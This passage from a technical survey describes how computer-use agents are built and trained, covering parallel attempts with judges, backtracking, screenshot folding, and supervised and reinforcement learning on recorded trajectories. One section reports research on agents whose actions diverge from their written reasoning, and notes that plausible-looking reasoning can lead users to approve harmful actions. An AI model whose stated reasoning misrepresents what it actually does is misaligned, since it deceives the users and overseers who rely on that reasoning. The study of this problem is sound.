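The narratives and the side-by-side comparison both helped. When the judge received only screenshots from GPT-5 Mini's attempts, the score was 56.0%. When an existing judge rated each attempt separately, the score was 50.4%, barely better than making one attempt.

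The judge still limits performance. In a test with two attempts by GPT-5 and two by Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded on 79.1% of tasks, but the attempt the judge chose succeeded on only 71.6%. With ten attempts by GPT-5, there were 159 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed. On these tasks, the judge chose a successful attempt 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's scripts. The scripts can reject valid solutions, so the team checked the judge's apparent mistakes by hand and raised the figure to 92.8%. The true accuracy may be somewhat lower, because checking only the apparent mistakes could not lower the figure.

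Of the 12 remaining mistakes, eight came from false statements in the narratives. In one of these, the VLM missed a minus sign. In the other four mistakes, the screen-based part of the agent had overwritten the coding agent's correct work. The judge preferred these attempts, apparently because they had produced longer narratives.

One GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72, so ten cost about $7.20, excluding the cost of judging them. When the total number of steps was small, one long attempt beat several short ones because the short ones ran out of steps before finishing.

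### Going back to an earlier screen

An agent can also try one route, notice that it has failed, and go back. Checking only the latest action often isn't enough, because a mistake may not become clear until several steps later. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the agent go back more than one step. It treats a task as a depth-first search, in which the agent follows one path as far as it can and, when it gets stuck, returns to the nearest earlier screen that still has untried options.

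The system has three parts. A planner writes a list of subtasks and marks each as pending or completed. An executor chooses and carries out the actions. After each action, a tracker updates the list and decides whether to continue, backtrack, give up or finish. The executor backtracks with ordinary actions, using the history as a guide, and the tracker checks whether this has restored a valid state. If so, the system records the failed path, and the planner writes a new plan that avoids it.

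BEAP-Agent completed 28.2% of OSWorld tasks within 50 steps, using GPT-4o as planner and tracker and UI-TARS-1.5-7B as executor. Without backtracking it completed 26.3%, or about seven fewer tasks. It completed 23.6% without the tracker, but removing the tracker also disables backtracking, so perhaps 2.7 of the 4.6 points lost come from no longer keeping the list up to date. These models are weak by current standards, and a stronger agent could gain less or more.

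The agent backtracked in 35.8% of tasks, and 65.5% of its attempts reached a valid state, in 2.72 steps on average. In Chrome, where pages change visibly and usually have a way back, more than 80% of attempts succeeded.

The search treats each screen as the full state of the computer, but a screen shows only part of that state. If the agent types 18 into the wrong workbook, saves it and returns to the inbox, the screen looks the same as before, but the workbook still contains the error.

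### A demonstration in the prompt

Sometimes the agent lacks information about how a particular person or company does a task, such as which folder to use or what to call the file. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes an agent that can take a recorded demonstration as part of its prompt.

Before the task starts, the system divides the recording into subtasks. Each has a goal, a completion test, and a list of steps that describe screen elements by their appearance. The steps contain no coordinates, so the agent can't simply replay them. For the email task, the first subtask might be "find the tape figure", which is complete when the supplier's message is open and the figure is visible.

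During the task, the prompt shows a checklist of all the goals but the detailed steps only for the current subtask. A pointer n marks that subtask. When the screen meets the test, the model writes a special action, and the harness moves the pointer:

n ← min(n + 1, N)

where N is the number of subtasks. The team trained the model to give the live screenshot priority over the demonstration, so it can skip steps that no longer apply and add ones that the recording left out.

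On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the 27-billion-parameter model's rate of full completion from 17.2% to 35.4% and its average progress from 67.9% to 81.1%. On 30 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%.

For the 33 office tasks, each demonstration was a successful run of the same task by a stronger agent. The gain therefore shows only how well UI-Mate follows a known solution, which is useful for work that someone repeats every month. The team built a separate set of 45 tasks, with human recordings of related but not identical work, to test whether a demonstration of one task helps with another.

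### Methods that need an undo

An agent can use reasoning, a separate planner, competing proposals or demonstrations even when its actions are irreversible, because the harness carries out only one sequence of actions. The agent may still choose the wrong action, but these methods don't depend on undoing it.

Backtracking does need actions that the agent can undo. Closing a menu or pressing Ctrl+Z is easy to reverse, but sending an email isn't.

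Parallel attempts need isolated copies of the computer instead. Each attempt can run in its own virtual machine, and the system discards the attempts it doesn't choose. This protects local files but not anything the copies share. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give email, cloud storage and shopping carts as examples. If the task included emailing the supplier a thank-you note, ten attempts could send it ten times.

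### What 300 screenshots cost

A small screenshot takes about 1,000 tokens, so 300 of them would take about 300,000. Claude Opus 4.7 needed slightly more than 300 turns on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. The harness also resends the history at every turn, so if it kept every screenshot, it would send 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150 images over 300 turns, or about 45 million tokens.

Servers avoid much of the repeated work with a cache. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the next prompt begins with the same tokens, the server can reuse the stored vectors and process only what is new. But if something changes near the beginning, the server has to recompute everything from that point on.

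*ReFold* (2026) compared six strategies on 50 coding tasks and found that removing parts of the history invalidates the cache and loses information that the agent may need again.

That second drawback matters because many tasks depend on old information. In OSWorkerBench, the set of 100 office tasks that accompanies UI-Mate, 67 require the agent to find something and use it much later.

### Four ways to shorten the history

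*When History Is Multimodal* (2026) treats a context manager as a function that turns the full history into something smaller that fits a budget. The main choices differ in what happens to the 18 if the agent read the email 60 turns ago:

| Method | What the prompt contains | Is the 18 still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | The most recent turns | No, unless a later turn repeated it |
| Written summary | A summary of older turns, then the recent ones | Only if the summary includes it |
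| External memory | Recent turns, plus entries retrieved from a store | Only if the system stored it and retrieves it |
| Folding | The text of all turns, with images only for recent ones | Only if the model wrote it down at the time |

A sliding window is simple and takes little compute, but it drops old turns whether or not they matter. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which describes a computer-use agent called SCOPE, warns that moving the window at every step can also disrupt reasoning that spans several steps. SCOPE keeps a compact list of all past actions, so the model at least has a record of what it did.

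Summaries can preserve a fact from any point in the task, but the model has to judge what will matter later. "Read the supplier's email" accurately summarizes one turn but doesn't help the model fill in C4. *Context as an Environment* (2026) notes that the agent can't recover anything the summary leaves out. The paper's alternative, Scroll, keeps the entire session outside the prompt and lets the model write small programs to search it. *Folio* (2026) and *ReFold* also shorten the prompt while letting the agent retrieve the original material.

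External memory can also carry knowledge from one task to the next. *SE-GA* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses three stores. Episodic memory holds the current task's actions, with the screenshots before and after each, but the model receives only those within a sliding window. Semantic memory holds general rules, such as logging in before opening a restricted page. Experiential memory holds past attempts and a summary of the lessons from each.

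To retrieve a rule, the system turns the current instruction into a vector q and compares it with a vector k for the instruction that the rule came from:

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The prompt then includes the rules with the highest scores. For past attempts, the score also takes account of how similar the screens look:

score = λ × (similarity of instructions) + (1 − λ) × (similarity of screens)

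where λ sets the balance between the two.

This could help an agent that has updated the workbook before, since it might retrieve a note on where the supplier's emails are. But it may not help the agent recall the 18, because once the email is outside the sliding window, the figure is in neither the rules nor the summaries of earlier tasks. SE-GA's reported score on a test of phone actions was 75.8%, but it's unclear how much its memory contributed, because Jin and colleagues also trained the model on the data it collected.

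### Folding in blocks of ten

Qwen-CUA uses folding, which means its harness replaces old screenshots with a short fixed placeholder but keeps the reasoning and actions that went with them. It does this in blocks, following a simple rule.

Let T be the number of screenshots so far and k the number folded, starting at zero. The budget is 20 visible screenshots and the block size is 10. Before each call to the model, the harness applies this rule:

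while T − k > 20: k ← k + 10

At step 20, T − k is 20, so nothing happens. At step 21 it is 21, which is over the budget, so k becomes 10. The oldest ten screenshots turn into placeholders, and 11 stay visible. The harness then folds nothing more until step 31:

| Step | Folded screenshots | Visible screenshots | Number visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 1–20 | 20 |
| 21 | 1–10 | 11–21 | 11 |
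| 22 | 1–10 | 11–22 | 12 |
| 30 | 1–10 | 11–30 | 20 |
| 31 | 1–20 | 21–31 | 11 |
| 300 | 1–280 | 281–300 | 20 |

At step 300 the prompt contains about 20,000 image tokens instead of 300,000.

Dropping to 11 screenshots when the budget allows 20 makes the cache useful. If the harness instead folded one screenshot per turn and always kept the latest 20, each turn would change a screenshot near the start of the visible part. The server would then have to process all 20 visible screenshots again each turn, or 200 over ten turns.

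With blocks of ten, the server processes 11 screenshots at step 21. From step 22 to step 30, each prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so the server processes only the new screenshot. That makes 11 + 9 = 20 screenshots over ten turns, a tenth as many. The server also processes less of the text between the screenshots, for the same reason.

*Qwen-CUA* credits Anthropic's guidance on computer use for the idea of removing old material in batches. SCOPE also folds screenshots in blocks. Neither agent needs another model to write summaries. Qwen-CUA uses the same folded form in training.

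Folding limits the images kept in the history but not the text. Qwen-CUA wrote an average of about 1,100 tokens per turn on OSWorld 2.0, slightly more than a small screenshot uses. On very long tasks, the accumulated text can become a larger problem than the images.

### A figure that was only in the picture

Suppose the agent opens the supplier's email at step 5 and writes, "The email is open. Next, check the other invoices." By the time it reaches the workbook at step 25, a placeholder has replaced the screenshot of the email, and the 18 is no longer in the prompt. The agent can reopen the email, which takes a few turns, or ask the user. It may also type a plausible number without noticing that it no longer has the real one.

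If the agent had written "tape, June: 18" at step 5, the figure would still be in its history. But if it had misread the email and written 16, that error would also have stayed in the history, and the image that could correct it would be gone.

An agent can reopen an email to reread it, but a notification may have disappeared or a web page may have changed. Qwen-CUA's `screenshot` action captures only the current screen. A harness could store the folded images and let the model request one by its step number, much as Scroll and *ReFold* do for text.

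Results on MyPCBench, the set of tasks on a simulated person's desktop, are consistent with this weakness. Qwen-CUA fully completed 63% of the tasks labelled long-horizon, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 46% and GPT-5.5 at 27%. On the tasks labelled aggregation, it fully completed 55%, behind Opus at 80% and GPT-5.5 at 60%. Aggregation tasks, which combine information from several places, may depend more on keeping exact values than on continuing for many steps. But both groups are small parts of a 184-task benchmark, and the models differ in much more than their memory.

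### When the reasoning and the action disagree

Written plans and folding both rely on the text that the model writes before it acts, but nothing in the design forces the action to match that text. The reasoning can influence the action, but so can the screenshot and the rest of the prompt. For some training examples, made from recordings of people at work, the Qwen team gave a model the person's action and had it write the reasoning afterwards.

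Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, looked for such disagreements in phone agents. For each step, they used a model to work out which action the written reasoning implied. They then compared both that action and the agent's real one with the correct answer. This gives two kinds of mismatch:

- An execution gap: the reasoning implies the correct action, but the agent does something else.
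- A reasoning gap: the agent takes the correct action, but its reasoning implies a different one.

In tests of six models on three datasets, execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of the 18 combinations. Both were rarer in larger versions of UI-TARS, but even the 72-billion-parameter model had execution gaps on more than 10% of steps.

An execution gap is weak evidence that the model ignored its plan. The comparison required every detail of the action to match, so writing "tap Send" and then missing the button would count as a gap. Some gaps are probably ordinary grounding errors. The model that interpreted the reasoning also received the screenshot, so when the reasoning was vague, it may sometimes have inferred the correct action from the screen.

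Reasoning gaps are better evidence, because it is hard to explain a correct action by reasoning that pointed to a different one. On one dataset, AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS chose the correct action more often than their reasoning implied it. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts learned in supervised fine-tuning, where a model can learn which action usually follows a certain screen without using the reasoning text in between.

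*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) sets a stricter standard for each step. The action must match the stated intention, and the response must also be based on what the screen shows. If an agent writes "the email says 18" and types 18 while the email is hidden behind another window, its action matches its intention but its response isn't based on the screen.

Dong and colleagues warn that an agent's plausible reasoning can lead users to approve harmful actions. Their study covers older phone agents, and it compares reasoning with actions without changing either. A more direct test of whether actions follow from reasoning would be to change a number in the agent's reasoning, for example from 18 to 81, and see which one it types.

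## Learning from demonstrations: supervised fine-tuning on recorded computer use

A general VLM needs further training before it can operate software well. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, give a score of 4.5% on OSWorld for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training. To turn such a model into an agent, developers usually add three more stages:

| Stage | Typical data | What it mainly adds |
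|---|---|---|
| General training | Text, photographs, documents | Reading, world knowledge, following instructions |
| Further training on interfaces | Element positions, descriptions of screens, tutorials | What controls look like, what they do and where they are |
| SFT on trajectories | Recorded tasks, step by step | The action format, and which step comes next in a given program |
| RL | The model's own attempts | Doing reliably what the model could already do sometimes |

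The boundaries between training stages are loose. For *OpenCUA*, an open collection of data, tools and models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model first on 250 billion tokens of mixed interface and general data, then on 16 billion tokens with more emphasis on trajectories. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model in a single stage of 200 billion tokens, 60% of which were general data. Adding general text slightly improved the agent, perhaps because it helped the model understand instructions.

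Reinforcement learning (RL) can add fairly little on top of supervised fine-tuning. *Qwen-CUA* reports that RL raised the model's score on a set of held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770 in the last round of training.

### The objective and one training example

SFT trains the model to reproduce recorded steps. Suppose a step contains reasoning cₜ and an action aₜ, and follows an instruction i and a history hₜ that includes the current screenshot. The loss for that step is

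L(θ) = −log π_θ(cₜ, aₜ | i, hₜ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training lowers the average of this loss over all recorded steps. Since the model writes one token at a time, the loss is a sum with one term per token. A recorded token adds about 0.1 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

Here is a made-up example for the supplies workbook, in the format that *GUI-Libra* uses:

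| Part | Content | Adds to the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The list of allowed actions and their arguments | No |
| Instruction | Fill in the June total in Supplies.xlsx and save the file | No |
| Previous actions | Open Supplies.xlsx | No |
| Screenshot | The workbook, with C5 empty | No |
| Reasoning | The workbook is open. The June figures are 130, 52 and 18, which add up to 200. The total belongs in C5, so the next step is to select that cell. | Yes |
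| Action | `{"action_type": "Click", "action_description": "Select cell C5", "action_target": "The empty cell in the Total row, under June", "value": "None", "point_2d": [210, 237]}` | Yes |

The first four parts are only context, so the model doesn't learn to predict what a user will ask or what the screen will show. The action description, "Select cell C5", becomes part of the history in the next example. A recording of 18 steps gives 18 such examples, and the history in each comes from the recording, even if the model would have acted differently.

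### Where the trajectories come from

Text and photographs are plentiful online, but records of exactly where someone clicked are rare. Four projects obtained them in different ways:

| Project | Source of the actions | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | People working on their own computers | 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps | 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified (72B model) |
| ScaleCUA | Random exploration and human experts | 19,000 trajectories, averaging 9 steps | 17.7% on OSWorld (largest model) |
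| VideoAgentTrek | Models that infer actions from YouTube videos | 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos | 15.8% on OSWorld-Verified (7B model) |
| UI-Mate | Agents' own attempts, after filtering | – | 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified (27B model, after RL) |

The first three results are from 2025 and the last is from August 2026. The projects also started from different base models, so the scores can't be used to rank the sources of data.

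OpenCUA records people using computers with a tool that runs in the background and captures the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree. One task can produce thousands of events, so a program merges keystrokes into text and drops most mouse movements. The program also pairs each click with a screenshot from before the pointer started moving, because a screenshot taken just before the click would show the pointer already on the button and reveal where to click.

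Collecting the tasks took six months, and the dataset cost about $32,000, or $1.40 per task. That is cheap, but Wang and colleagues note that the annotators didn't always know the best method. A model trained on recordings of someone who never uses shortcuts won't learn to use them. The 72B model also trained on 8,000 trajectories generated by OpenAI's o3 with Jedi as its grounding model, so its score doesn't reflect human recordings alone.

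ScaleCUA covers Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, Apple's mobile systems and the web. Liu and colleagues first let VLMs explore the software, but the models' biases made the trajectories too similar. A simple program that chose random actions reached a much wider range of screens. Most of the dataset's more than 15,000 trajectories without a clear goal came from this program. Random actions can show what a menu contains, but not when to open it. Experts helped to supply another 4,000 trajectories with clear goals.

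ScaleCUA's best score on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks, was 47.4%. GUI-Libra reports 24.0% for the 32B ScaleCUA model with a 15-step limit, which shows how much a score can depend on test settings.

Unlabelled tutorial videos show people using software but contain no record of their clicks. Lu and colleagues trained one model to find when an action happens and another to work out its details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. Both models learned from OpenCUA's recordings, where the true actions are known. A small detector first discarded footage without a mouse pointer, which cut about 10,000 hours of video to 7,377.

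The resulting labels contain many errors. On test recordings, the first model found about 70% of all actions but only 8% of single key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. If someone typed 200 in cell C5 and pressed Enter, the label would probably leave out the Enter. In a manual check of 500 labels from YouTube videos, 65.8% described an action that would plausibly have produced the change on the screen.

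The video data still helped. The 7B model completed 9.3% of tasks after SFT on clean human recordings alone. When it was trained on video first, it completed 14.1% with a limit of 20 steps and 15.8% with a limit of 50. Half the video data produced most of the gain, with 13.3% of tasks completed at 50 steps. The video stage also included some grounding examples, which may account for part of the improvement.

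**Filtered attempts by agents.** Agents can produce their own demonstrations. *UI-Mate* describes a pipeline that writes tasks, sets up the files and programs, lets agents attempt the tasks and removes invalid or incomplete attempts. The resulting records include the exact actions and the agent's reasoning, but they can cover only what some agent managed to do. The team warns that short tasks in a single program accumulate because they are easy to create, while long workflows and recoveries from errors remain scarce. To find the gaps, the team sorts the skills in its data into a tree, then collects more examples to fill them.

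### Reasoning written after the click

A recording of someone using a spreadsheet shows that they clicked cell C5 but not why. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on screenshots and actions alone, using about 27,000 trajectories, it completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. With written reasoning and other changes to the training recipe, it completed 18.5%.

The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the reasoning. The model received the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshot and the recorded action, with a red mark where the person had clicked and an enlarged view of that spot. It then wrote reasoning that led to the click. In a separate role, the same model compared the screenshots from before and after each step and checked whether the reasoning fitted the action.

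The writer is given the recorded action and then has to explain it, so if the person clicked C5 by accident, it may invent a sensible purpose for the click. The writer may also have information that the agent will lack. In VideoAgentTrek, GPT-5 wrote the reasoning with access to the screen after the action and up to a minute of the narration that followed. A sentence like "this will open the export menu" may therefore describe something already shown to GPT-5. Training on such sentences could teach a model to sound certain about outcomes it cannot predict.

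The Qwen team gives the writer of the reasoning the earlier steps, the current screenshot and the recorded action, then discards reasoning that doesn't fit the screen or the action. The GUI-Libra team lets the writer choose a different action if it can justify one, and later removes steps whose parts don't match. These checks can catch contradictions, but they can't show that the person clicked for the stated reason.

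Invented reasons can still be useful for training. Wang and colleagues got the best results by training on a mix of three formats: a short description of the action, that description preceded by reasoning, and a version that also describes the screen. A model trained on all three completed 18.5% of tasks, compared with 13.1% for one trained only on the second format. When carrying out tasks, however, the trained model did best using the second format. Descriptions of the whole screen tended to include irrelevant elements, which may have distracted the model.

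### GUI-Libra: long reasoning and worse clicks

*GUI-Libra*, from February 2026, examines a drawback of this reasoning. The team had a model write reasoning for existing phone and web recordings, averaging 210 tokens per step, while the earlier datasets in the paper's comparison had 85 or fewer. It then fine-tuned small Qwen models and tested their grounding on ScreenSpot-v2.

The longer a model's response was, the less often its click landed in the right place, and accuracy was especially poor beyond 250 tokens. That pattern alone doesn't show that reasoning causes the errors, because harder items may also prompt longer responses. A second test is more convincing. The team trained the same 3B model in three ways:

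- on locating elements only, which improved grounding a little;
- on actions without reasoning, which made it slightly worse;
- on actions with long reasoning, which made it much worse.

One possible cause is the training objective. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally. If an example has 200 tokens of reasoning, 40 for the action and 10 for the coordinates, the coordinates get only 4% of the total weight, even though the click depends on them.

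GUI-Libra's remedy has two parts. It trains on each example twice, once with the reasoning and once without it. It also gives more weight to the tokens that determine what happens on the screen. If c is the reasoning, a the action without its coordinates, g the coordinates, and |c|, |a| and |g| their lengths in tokens, the loss for one step is

L = −[log π(c | i, hₜ) + α_a log π(a | i, hₜ, c) + α_g log π(g | i, hₜ, c, a)] / (|c| + α_a|a| + α_g|g|)

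Setting both weights to 1 gives ordinary SFT. The team used α_a = 2 and α_g = 4. In the example above, this makes the weighted total 200 + 80 + 40 = 320 and raises the coordinates' share from 4% to 12.5%. In the copy without reasoning, their share is 40 out of 120, or a third.

These are the results for the 3B model:

| Training | Grounding, with reasoning | Grounding, without reasoning | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
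|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 3.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 73.4% | – | 5.2% |
| Adding examples without reasoning | 73.8% | 79.4% | 11.3% |
| Adding token weights | 76.2% | 81.0% | 13.0% |
| Adding RL | 83.4% | 83.2% | 25.2% |

The extra examples barely changed grounding when the model reasoned first, but they doubled its success on phone tasks. The weights improved grounding by about 2 points but changed the AndroidWorld result by only about two tasks, which could be due to chance. Even with both changes, the model clicked less accurately when it reasoned first than when it did not, and this gap disappeared only after reinforcement learning.

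Dropping the reasoning made the agent worse at finishing tasks. The version with token weights completed 13.0% of AndroidWorld tasks when it reasoned and 8.7% when it didn't. A model that had never trained on reasoning completed 5.2%. On recorded web pages, where a test checks one step at a time, the same weighted model did better without reasoning, at 37.1% against 32.0%. A developer who looked only at the web test would have turned reasoning off and made the agent worse at completing tasks on a live phone.

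The team also filtered its data. It had a Qwen model predict the action for each step ten times and discarded the step if fewer than three predictions matched the recording. A larger model then drew a box around the described target, and the team kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box. About half of the 170,000 steps remained, and the smaller dataset gave better results in most tests.

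### Qwen-CUA: new data, same starting point

A fixed set of demonstrations becomes less useful as the model improves, because it already handles much of what they teach. The Qwen team therefore trains in rounds, and each round begins with the failures of the latest model:

1. The team finds the training tasks that the model still can't do and the kinds of software where it is weak.
2. Updated teacher models produce new demonstrations for those tasks. People record others, including work in specialised software such as the 3D program Blender.
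3. The team filters the new material and combines it into a new SFT dataset.
4. It trains a fresh model on that dataset, always starting from the same checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before any SFT on trajectories.
5. RL follows, on tasks that the new model completes in some trial attempts but not all.

Starting again takes more training than continuing from the latest agent, but a bad habit from one round, such as ending tasks too early, returns in the next only if the new training teaches it again.

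Scores rose from round to round, but the teachers, the demonstrations and the RL tasks all changed together, so the team warns against treating the curve as a controlled experiment. *Qwen-CUA* also doesn't compare fresh starts with continued training, so the case for restarting is plausible but untested there.

### When the agent leaves the recorded path

Imitation works best when the agent sees the same screens as the people who recorded the demonstrations, but a single mistake can lead to a different screen. If the agent types a spreadsheet total in the wrong cell, the next screenshot shows a damaged column that may not appear in any recording. The model then has to choose an action for a situation it hasn't practised, which makes another mistake more likely.

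Very small differences in the starting state can change whether a model completes a task. Wang and colleagues ran one of their 7B models 16 times on OSWorld with random token sampling turned off. The starting states differed only in details such as the date. A single run completed 20.1% of the tasks, but 38.6% were completed in at least one of the 16 runs.

One remedy is to collect demonstrations for situations where the agent goes wrong, as the Qwen team does. The UI-Mate team breaks failed or stalled attempts into smaller tasks and gathers data on those. RL in live software goes further, because the agent trains on the screens its own actions produce. Qwen-CUA improved with RL in its last round, which suggests that RL helps even after several rounds of new demonstrations.

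### One recorded action, several right ones

An agent can save a workbook by pressing Ctrl+S or clicking the Save icon. If the recording shows the click, supervised fine-tuning makes the click more likely and usually makes the shortcut less likely, even though the shortcut also works.

A recording shows only one of the actions that might work at each step, but this matters less when there are many recordings. If 60% of people click and 40% use a shortcut, the model minimizes its loss by giving the two actions those same probabilities. The problem is more serious for rare situations with only one recording, and for tests that count every action except the recorded one as wrong. OpenCUA's offline test therefore accepts several actions at each step.

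*GUI-Libra* gives a bound that combines this problem with the previous one. For a task of at most H steps,

probability of success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

Here M is the average probability that the model takes the recorded action, and η is the probability that it takes a different but valid one. C measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. It is the largest ratio, across all screens, of how often the agent reaches a screen to how often that screen appears in the recordings.

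In a 20-step task with M = 0.90 and η = 0.08, the model disagrees with the recording on 10% of steps but is wrong on only 2%. If C = 1, the bound guarantees success in at least 1 − 20 × 0.02 = 60% of attempts. The guarantee falls to 20% if C = 2 and disappears if C = 3. The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings, but real agents do reach such screens.

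GUI-Libra filters steps by agreement, which removes many ambiguous or mislabelled actions. For the 3B model, this raised accuracy on multi-step phone tasks by 4.5 points, or about 18 of the 398 steps in the test. But the filter doesn't distinguish wrong labels from difficult steps that the checking model gets wrong, so it may also remove some of the most useful examples. RL that scores only the final result avoids the problem, since either way of saving the file earns the same reward.

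### Demonstrations without mistakes

Recording projects used to ask people for perfect demonstrations, which don't show anyone noticing and fixing an error. Wang and colleagues let their annotators make mistakes. When the checking model finds a wrong step, the researchers exclude that action from training but keep the later correction, with reasoning that explains what went wrong, so the model learns to correct mistakes without being trained to make them.

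This more reflective reasoning raised a 7B model's success rate on OSWorld from 11.5% to 15.3%, or about 14 more tasks. The team thinks better self-correction caused the gain, but they didn't measure its effect separately, and the new reasoning was also more detailed in other ways.

In one test run, the agent made such a recovery while trying to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It went to Chrome's online store by mistake and clicked "Sign In". On the sign-in page, it reasoned that a local extension might not need an account. It went back, opened the extensions page, turned on developer mode and found the button for loading a local folder.

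In many other attempts, the agent didn't recover. The team found agents repeating a click that had no effect, continuing after the task was finished, or inserting text one character away from the right place and judging it correct. Lu and colleagues argue that long tutorial videos teach persistence, because raising the limit from 20 steps to 50 improved their model but not the model without video training, though the improvement was only about six tasks.

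An agent that succeeds only some of the time still produces useful data for further training. OpenCUA's 72B model completed 45.0% of tasks in an average run, but about 53% at least once in three runs. On the additional tasks, it had already found a working sequence of actions, which reinforcement learning could make more likely.

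## Learning from attempts: reinforcement learning in live software

Reinforcement learning (RL) on complete tasks suits computer use because most tasks can be completed in many ways but have one end state that a program can check. The agent also practises recovering from its own mistakes. In their survey of RL for these agents, Hu and colleagues add that an agent can discover shorter ways to complete a task than the ones people demonstrated.

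The main drawback is how much hardware and time this training takes. Every attempt needs its own machine, with the right files and programs in a known starting state. Attempts are also slow. UI-TARS-2, a ByteDance agent from 2025, averaged 4.0 seconds per turn, so an attempt of 100 turns would take nearly seven minutes. Each attempt usually produces only a single score at the end, which doesn't show which actions led to it.

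### Rewards for single steps in recordings

Developers can avoid most of this cost by using recordings. The model proposes several actions for a recorded step, and a program rewards the ones that match what the person did. *GUI-Libra* does this with 40,000 steps and eight proposals for each:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (type × text × position)

Each factor is 1 or 0. The format must be valid, the action type must match, any typed text must overlap enough with the recorded text, and a click must land in the target's box.

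A correct action that differs from the recorded one therefore earns at most 0.1. GUI-Libra calls such a reward partially verifiable, because a match shows that an action was right but a mismatch doesn't show that it was wrong.

The team limits the damage in two ways. It adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after SFT. It also shrinks the negative updates by a factor

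λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the share of proposals that match the recording, and λ₀ and κ are settings. When most proposals match, the few that don't are more likely to be real errors, so they get closer to the full penalty.

The 3B model completed 25.2% of AndroidWorld tasks after RL with the KL penalty, 21.7% without it, and 20.0% with a penalty 50 times as strong. These differences are only four to six tasks, but the training curves are stronger evidence that the penalty helps. Training reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty, while success on recorded and live tests fell in the runs without it. Across saved versions of the models, accuracy on recorded steps also predicted live success better with the penalty (a correlation of 0.89) than without it (0.63).

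Rewarding one skill can weaken another. When the team added 20,000 grounding examples to the RL data, the 4B model gained 7.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but lost 5.2 on recorded web tasks.

*PRO-CUA* (2026) describes a compromise between training on recordings and training fully in live software. The current version of the agent attempts tasks in live software, which supplies realistic screens. A judge model then scores several candidate actions for each screen, and the agent learns from those scores. The agent can therefore learn from both failed and successful attempts without recorded answers, but its training depends on the judge model's scoring of each step.

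### Whole attempts: UI-TARS-2 and EvoCUA-1.5

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes RL on complete attempts. The agent practised finding information on the web, operating 690 websites and playing small browser games. These are its scores before and after RL:

| Test | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 64.6% | 73.3% |
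| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| 15 browser games (human score = 100) | 44.3 | 59.8 |

Most of the practice took place in a browser, so the gains on phones and desktops suggest that some of what the agent learned carries over. The OSWorld gain is about 17 tasks. During training, the agent began writing less reasoning per step and, on the general website tasks, taking fewer steps. The team suggests that once the model can predict the right action, longer reasoning brings no further benefit.

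ByteDance considered joint training on such different tasks too unstable and expensive. Instead, it trained separate copies of the SFT model, one for each kind of task, and took a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model performed almost as well as the best specialist in each area.

The EvoCUA project moved from learning from saved attempts to learning from live ones. *EvoCUA* (January 2026) reports 56.7% on OSWorld and attributes part of its remaining gap to the best closed models to the limits of learning from saved attempts. *EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) reports 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified after RL in live software. The researchers also changed how they chose tasks, so live practice may not account for the whole gain. Their curriculum combines tasks of suitable difficulty, replays of successes on difficult tasks, and a controlled number of impossible tasks.

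### Sixteen attempts at one task

RL tries to increase the expected reward J. The basic policy-gradient formula for the direction in which to change the model is

∇J = E[ r × ∇ log π(attempt) ]

where r is the reward, π(attempt) is the probability that the model gives to the actions in that attempt, and E means the average over attempts. The formula makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward.

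When rewards are only 0 or 1, this formula never directly lowers the probability of a failed attempt. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward lets it do so and makes the updates less noisy. The average direction of the updates stays the same, because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log π zero.

Qwen-CUA's training uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which puts different tasks on a common scale. The result for attempt i is its group-relative advantage, Aᵢ. GTA1 does the same for single clicks, but here the reward scores the state of the computer after a whole attempt. With 16 attempts at a task, the advantages depend on how many succeed:

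| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a strong push, while a group with identical results teaches the model nothing.

UI-TARS-2 uses an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which a second model estimates the expected reward from the history so far. This gives a separate baseline for each point in an attempt. In the team's early tests, PPO earned higher and steadier rewards than a group-relative method. But the second model had to be trained separately first, because its estimates were often negatively correlated with the actual rewards.

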